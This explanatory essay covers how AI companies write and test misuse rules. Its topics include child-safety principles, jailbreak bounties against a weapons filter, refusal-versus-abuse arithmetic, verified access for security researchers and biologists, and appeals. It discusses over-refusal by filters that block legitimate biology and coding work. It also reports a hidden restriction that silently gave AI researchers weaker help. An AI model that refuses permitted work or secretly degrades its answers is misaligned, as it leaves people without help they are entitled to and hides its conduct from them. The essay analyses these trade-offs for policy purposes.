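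Abuse-prevention specialists know how offenders behave and how they adapt after being blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A stated occupation is weak evidence because anyone can claim one. Specialists can also compare thousands of accounts and notice patterns that a professional reading one conversation would miss.

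Professionals mostly deal with honest colleagues, so they may underestimate abuse, while abuse-prevention specialists mostly see the worst cases and may overestimate it. Specialists also have little reason to loosen a rule, because a company is more likely to blame them for one disaster than for many needless refusals.

### Safety by Design

Child protection provides the clearest case of abuse-prevention specialists helping to write AI companies' commitments. In April 2024, Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to defend children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology, launched the Safety by Design principles. Thorn (2024) named nine companies that had committed to them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By March 2025, Thorn (2025) also listed Amazon and the image-generation company Invoke.

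The principles are meant to stop people from using AI to create or spread child sexual abuse material. They cover a model's development, deployment and maintenance. For example, a company should keep abuse material out of its training data, check a model for child-safety risks before release, and continue responding to new forms of abuse afterwards.

Thorn says it co-drafted the paper with All Tech Is Human and some of the participating companies. The companies still decide how to apply its principles. When Meta joined, it said it would apply them "as appropriate" (Meta, 2024).

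Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that every company report its progress each quarter. According to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed. The others, including the companies with the most users, chose annual reports. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), the first annual update, appeared 18 months after the launch and described "real wins". The updates rely on companies' own reports, so they are better evidence of activity than of children's safety.

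Signing the principles did not guarantee that a company's other rules would match them. Reuters reported 16 months after Meta signed that the company's internal chatbot guide had allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A child-protection specialist would almost certainly have objected to them, but Meta's public pledge did not give Thorn a chance to review the confidential guide.

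Outsiders also have trouble testing whether the safeguards work. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025) lists a lack of standard test data and legal ambiguity over red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, for images and videos. Because producing sexual images of children is a crime, a tester can't simply ask an image generator for them. Meta says it has run red-teaming exercises on child exploitation with experts and fixed the weaknesses they found, but an outside group without legal protection would take a serious risk by doing the same.

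Almost no profession needs an AI system to produce such images, so a strict rule against them does little harm. The harm arises in borderline cases, for instance when a filter also blocks sex education.

### Testing a draft from both sides

Anthropic asks outside specialists to look for weaknesses in its rules before offenders find them, a practice it calls policy vulnerability testing. It describes the testing as in-depth and covering a variety of policy topics. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, a summary of the company's methods, says these topics include terrorism, radicalisation and misinformation.

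During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, to learn when Claude might give voters outdated information. The company then added a banner directing people to a reliable source. The change was modest, but outsiders can see who advised the company, what the problem was, and how the company responded.

Anthropic has also paid people to attack its safeguards. In 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for a general way past an unreleased filter meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter followed written principles on what to allow, so the exercise tested those principles as well as the software. Anthropic says that American and British government testers add expertise in intelligence analysis and in modelling how attackers behave.

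These exercises test for harmful requests that get past the filter. The $25,000 bounty paid nothing to a toxicologist who found 50 legitimate questions that the filter blocked, although that finding could have improved the rule just as much. A company that rewards people only for finding missed harmful requests will tend to have rules that are too strict.

A better test would pay for both kinds of discovery and run in this order:

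1. Professionals write several hundred requests from their real work, including ones that look alarming out of context.
2. Abuse-prevention specialists write several hundred harmful requests, many of them resembling the professionals' requests.
3. The company runs both sets through a model that follows the draft rule, and counts the mistakes.
4. Both groups examine the mistakes together and revise the rule.
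5. The company tests the revision on new requests that neither group has seen, so that nobody can tune the rule to the original set.

In the third step, the professionals would learn which misuse their preferred wording would allow, and the specialists would learn whose work their own wording would block. A small test can miss rare failures. If a filter stops all 500 harmful requests in a set, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 0.6%, and the test provides little evidence about tactics the specialists did not think of.

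### How many refusals is one abuse worth?

Even a perfect test can't show which mistakes matter more. In an invented example, an AI system receives 1,000,000 requests on a sensitive subject, and 5,000 of them are abusive. The company can choose between two rules.

| | Broad rule | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests stopped | 4,500 | 4,000 |
| Abusive requests that succeed | 500 | 1,000 |
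| Legitimate requests refused | 199,000 | 19,900 |

The narrower rule lets 500 more abusive requests succeed and prevents 179,100 wrongful refusals, or about 358 for each additional abusive success. It is therefore better only if one additional abusive success does less harm than about 358 wrongful refusals.

The same numbers in the table can favor different rules, depending on how severe the harm is. If the abuse is a spam email, the narrower rule is clearly better, since few people would refuse 358 legitimate requests to stop one more. If the abuse is a sexual image of a real child, most people would accept far more than 358 refusals to prevent it.

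The number of people on each side is a poor guide to how strict a rule should be. Legitimate users vastly outnumber offenders in almost every field, so going by numbers would nearly always favour a looser rule. An expert panel's vote can also mislead. If nine penetration testers and one fraud investigator vote nine to one for the looser rule, the result mostly reflects whom the company invited.

Average harm also has to be estimated carefully, because one catastrophe can outweigh hundreds of minor abuses. Suppose 500 extra abuses succeed, of which 499 each do as much harm as ten refusals and one does as much as a million. The average harm per abuse is then equal to that of about 2,010 refusals, so the broad rule is better even though nearly all the extra abuses are minor.

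Refusals also vary in severity, and what professionals know about this can change the answer. Suppose 1% of the wrongful refusals affect someone in the middle of an emergency, such as a hospital's security team during an attack, and each does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary refusals. The threshold then rises from 358 ordinary refusals to about 3,900. Abuse-prevention specialists have no easy way of knowing about that 1%, because a refused request from a hospital may look the same as one from a hobbyist.

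The table also assumes that offenders don't react to the rule. If they do, a rule that was right at launch could become wrong within weeks. If offenders learn what the narrower rule misses, and it then stops only 2,500 of the 5,000 abusive requests, the threshold falls from 358 to about 90. If their success also attracts more offenders and abusive requests double, with half still getting through, the threshold falls to about 40.

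Offenders' ability to adapt can also weaken the case for a broad rule. If they find a way around it, its extra refusals mainly affect honest people. A refused offender may also get the same help from another system, and then the refusal prevents less harm than it seems to. The comparison should count only the harm that this company's model adds.

### Which rules should stay closed?

Some rules, such as the ban on helping to build biological weapons, should be fixed prohibitions because one successful attack would do more harm than any plausible number of refusals to legitimate users. Allowing no exceptions for professionals also removes the incentive to pose as one.

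Anthropic applies this approach to cybersecurity. Escape describes two categories of activity that are blocked by default: dual-use work, which can help both attackers and defenders, and activity that is almost always malicious, such as developing ransomware (software that locks up victims' files for payment). Users can get an exception only for dual-use work. In a letter to an approved member of its security programme, Anthropic (2026) confirms that ransomware development stays blocked even for verified users.

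Professionals can still help to decide where a prohibition ends. A carelessly worded ban on developing ransomware could also cover an analyst who takes captured ransomware apart to help victims recover their files. Professions should be able to propose clearer wording through a formal review, in which abuse-prevention specialists test it. Individual users should not be able to argue for an exception in a conversation.

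Defaults suit less severe harms, where professional input matters more because context often changes the right answer. A question about how scammers win people's trust could come from a bank's fraud trainer, a novelist or a scammer. Answering it could do limited harm, and many public warnings already contain the answer. By default, the AI can explain the warning signs without writing a ready-to-use script, and fraud trainers can say which details their students need.

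### Verified access for security researchers

Verified access lets a company apply different rules to different users. Suppose that, in the example above, verified professionals send 50,000 of the legitimate requests and ten abusive ones, perhaps from a stolen account. Lifting the broad rule for this group would prevent about 10,000 wrongful refusals and let through nine more abusive requests, or one for every 1,100 refusals prevented. Moving everyone to the narrower rule would prevent only about a third as many refusals per additional abusive request. However, verified users also get more powerful help, so a single abuser among them could do much more damage.

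OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. It acknowledged that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted its policies and filters. The programme at first relied on automated identity checks. In April, OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove they worked as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals can verify themselves, and companies can request access for a team.

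The higher tiers included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI first gave to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* says the programme's approved uses included security education, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research. OpenAI planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards checking who uses them. The two Daybreak tiers followed in August.

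Anthropic was more restrictive at first. In April it gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Since October it has offered a wider, three-tier scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
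| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Every tier still prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, among other things. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and meet security requirements such as multi-factor login. The security requirements matter because a stolen account would give a criminal the professional's access. Anthropic also records what members do, though some organisations are exempt.

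People outside the scheme also benefited. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two versions of one model, released in September 2026. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, and Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic began letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, although it still sends requests to write exploits to an older model. It expected the updated safeguards to interrupt the average session in Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% less often than before. When a company improves its default safeguards this much, fewer people need to prove who they are.

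### Biologists and Fable 5

Biologists have had a harder time than security researchers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give someone developing a weapon help they could not find elsewhere.

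Anthropic gives good examples of why legitimate research is hard to distinguish from misuse. Making a live vaccine means growing the organism that the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that screened only for dangerous materials would have blocked both.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are allowed, with feedback from experts inside and outside the company. The update, announced on 7 August, cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Patients can now ask about lab results, and clinicians get more help with their work. Fable still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic says Fable is not yet usable for professional biology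 research or drug development.

The 85% figure covers only one side of the trade-off. Anthropic said the new filter would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but it did not publish how many more harmful ones the filter missed. It also did not name the experts or say what each one changed. The episode shows that a company can remove many refusals by describing legitimate work more precisely, but outsiders can't calculate how much the change reduced safety.

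OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives approved biologists more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons. The program is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. They request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they plan to do.

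Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. It enrolled a first group of scientists over the summer and has since expanded the programme, with looser biology safeguards on several models. Approval under Anthropic's security programme doesn't count towards this one, so a researcher who studies the security of laboratory software may need to qualify for both.

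A dispute in September shows how hard it is to judge complaints of wrongful blocking. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that Anthropic had cut off researchers' access. Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026), which summarises a New York Times story, says the company blocked several scientists' accounts but could not establish whether they had criminal aims. Anthropic may have stopped a dangerous project or interrupted harmless research. The conversations may look the same in both cases, so a fair decision would need outside evidence, such as an employer's confirmation or a biosafety committee's approval.

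### Who gets left out?

Verified access works best for people with an employer, a recognised qualification and time for paperwork. Under Anthropic's security programme, an independent researcher can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, even if they do the same authorised testing as someone at a large firm.

Small firms can apply for Red Team Access but may need to provide more evidence. An established firm can rely on one item, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and recent evidence of its work. A self-employed tester with no accreditation or credit would not qualify, because they are only one person.

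An in-house team has to show that its organisation has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. A bank can easily provide this evidence, but a rural hospital or a small charity may have none of it and need protection just as much.

Location and clients also matter. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says the company considers the risk that someone could force a member to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Both concerns are sensible, but an honest researcher can't change their country's laws. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations while it worked with the government to expand access.

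The biology programmes can be even harder to enter without an institution. A scientist at a community laboratory probably has no service agreement with OpenAI or account representative to ask. Cheaper subscriptions don't solve this. In August 2026 Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted places to research groups led by a principal investigator at an academic or non-profit institution, but biologists and chemists who took them were still limited to its Opus models.

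OpenAI has set itself a fairer standard. Help Net Security reports that it wants to use objective criteria to make advanced capabilities available to "legitimate actors of all sizes". OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the programme's first organisations, which include open-source security teams and large businesses, but a list of members doesn't show whom the company turned away. To let others check whether it meets its standard, OpenAI could publish how many individuals, small firms and large companies apply, how many it approves, and how long each group waits.

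Like an occupational licence, these conditions may also protect established firms from new competitors. Some unequal treatment is justified because a large firm can supervise its staff and control their devices. Policy writers still need to check whether each requirement reduces abuse or merely identifies people who already have credentials.

Professional bodies and universities could vouch for people who lack the usual evidence. They could also host a supervised workspace where an independent researcher uses the more permissive model on an authorised project, with the host keeping the records. Someone should cover the cost for researchers who can't pay. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company has already set aside $35 million to help secure open-source software. Companies could use similar funds to pay for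 hosted access.

### How much should companies keep secret?

Keeping a rule secret can prevent the people best placed to criticise it from pointing out its flaws. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users when the restriction applied. The company estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it made the restriction visible, apologised, and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

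The problem for AI researchers, the affected profession, was larger than the small percentage suggests. A researcher who sees a refusal can complain or use another tool, but one who unknowingly receives weaker help may blame their own idea and abandon it, or publish a result that relies on that help. Hidden restrictions also leave gaps in the evidence a company needs, because people can't report a wrongful restriction they don't know about.

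Confidentiality can also keep useful knowledge from other defenders. Partners in Project Glasswing originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic began letting them share findings, tools and advice with regulators, software maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

The case for some secrecy is also strong. If a company publishes exactly what triggers a filter, offenders can plan around it before they send a message. Security engineers traditionally prefer systems that stay safe even when everyone knows how they work, such as a good cipher with a secret key. But an AI filter has no separate key that a company can change after a leak, so the company has to protect the details of what the filter catches.

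However, determined offenders can learn something about a secret rule through repeated attempts, and losing an account may matter little to them. A professional with one account in their own name has more to lose, so secrecy can leave honest users less certain about the rule than the people the rule targets.

A company can reduce this problem by publishing a rule's purpose, the kinds of work it restricts, examples of permitted work, and its error rates. It should always tell users when a safeguard has changed or blocked an answer, but it can keep the detection signals, exact thresholds and test questions confidential. Anthropic came fairly close to this in its biology update. It named the research fields that its filter still restricts and explained that the filter also blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, but it kept the detailed rules private and published no figure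 for the harmful requests the filter missed.

Trusted outsiders can examine the confidential part. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment and 110 pages of additional material. In SecureBio's test, the safeguards refused 94.2% of hazardous prompts. Anthropic's August announcement lacked this kind of figure, although written prompts are easier to count than offenders who adapt.

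SecureBio's expertise is in preventing harm, so a working virologist reading the same material might have noticed different mistakes. A company could give a few professionals the same confidential access. They would have to keep the details secret but could publish their overall judgement, even if it was critical.

### Appeals and review dates

Appeals can correct individual mistakes and show where a rule is failing. Anthropic's letter to the approved security professional offers a form for reporting suspected wrongful blocks, and says staff will review the block and use the feedback to refine the safeguards. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees policy violations, and its description of the programme mentions no independent reviewer.

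In a stronger system, someone who was not involved in the original decision would review the appeal, with advice from a person who knows the field. The professional would receive a reason general enough not to reveal how the filter works, such as "we could not confirm that the client authorised this test". Urgent cases need a faster route, because a security team under attack can't wait a week for an answer. The company could also publish how often appeals succeed. If half of virologists' appeals succeed but only 2% of everyone else's do, the rule on virology probably needs rewriting.

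Offenders will also use appeals, both to regain access and to learn how they were detected. That is a good reason to keep the explanations general and have abuse-prevention specialists check appeals for patterns, but not to refuse appeals, since a mistaken block can stop someone's work altogether.

Review dates help companies correct rules that were right when written but no longer are. Anthropic revised its broad biology filter about two months after launch. If it had published a review date, biologists would have known how long to expect the strictest version to last, and the company would have faced pressure to explain any delay.

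A review should be held early if abuse suddenly rises, if a new model has stronger capabilities, or if a freely available rival gives the same help, because refusals then prevent less harm. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a stronger cybersecurity filter, it acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. In an early review, reviewers could have asked programmers how much time they were losing and abuse-prevention specialists whether attackers had already found a way around the filter.
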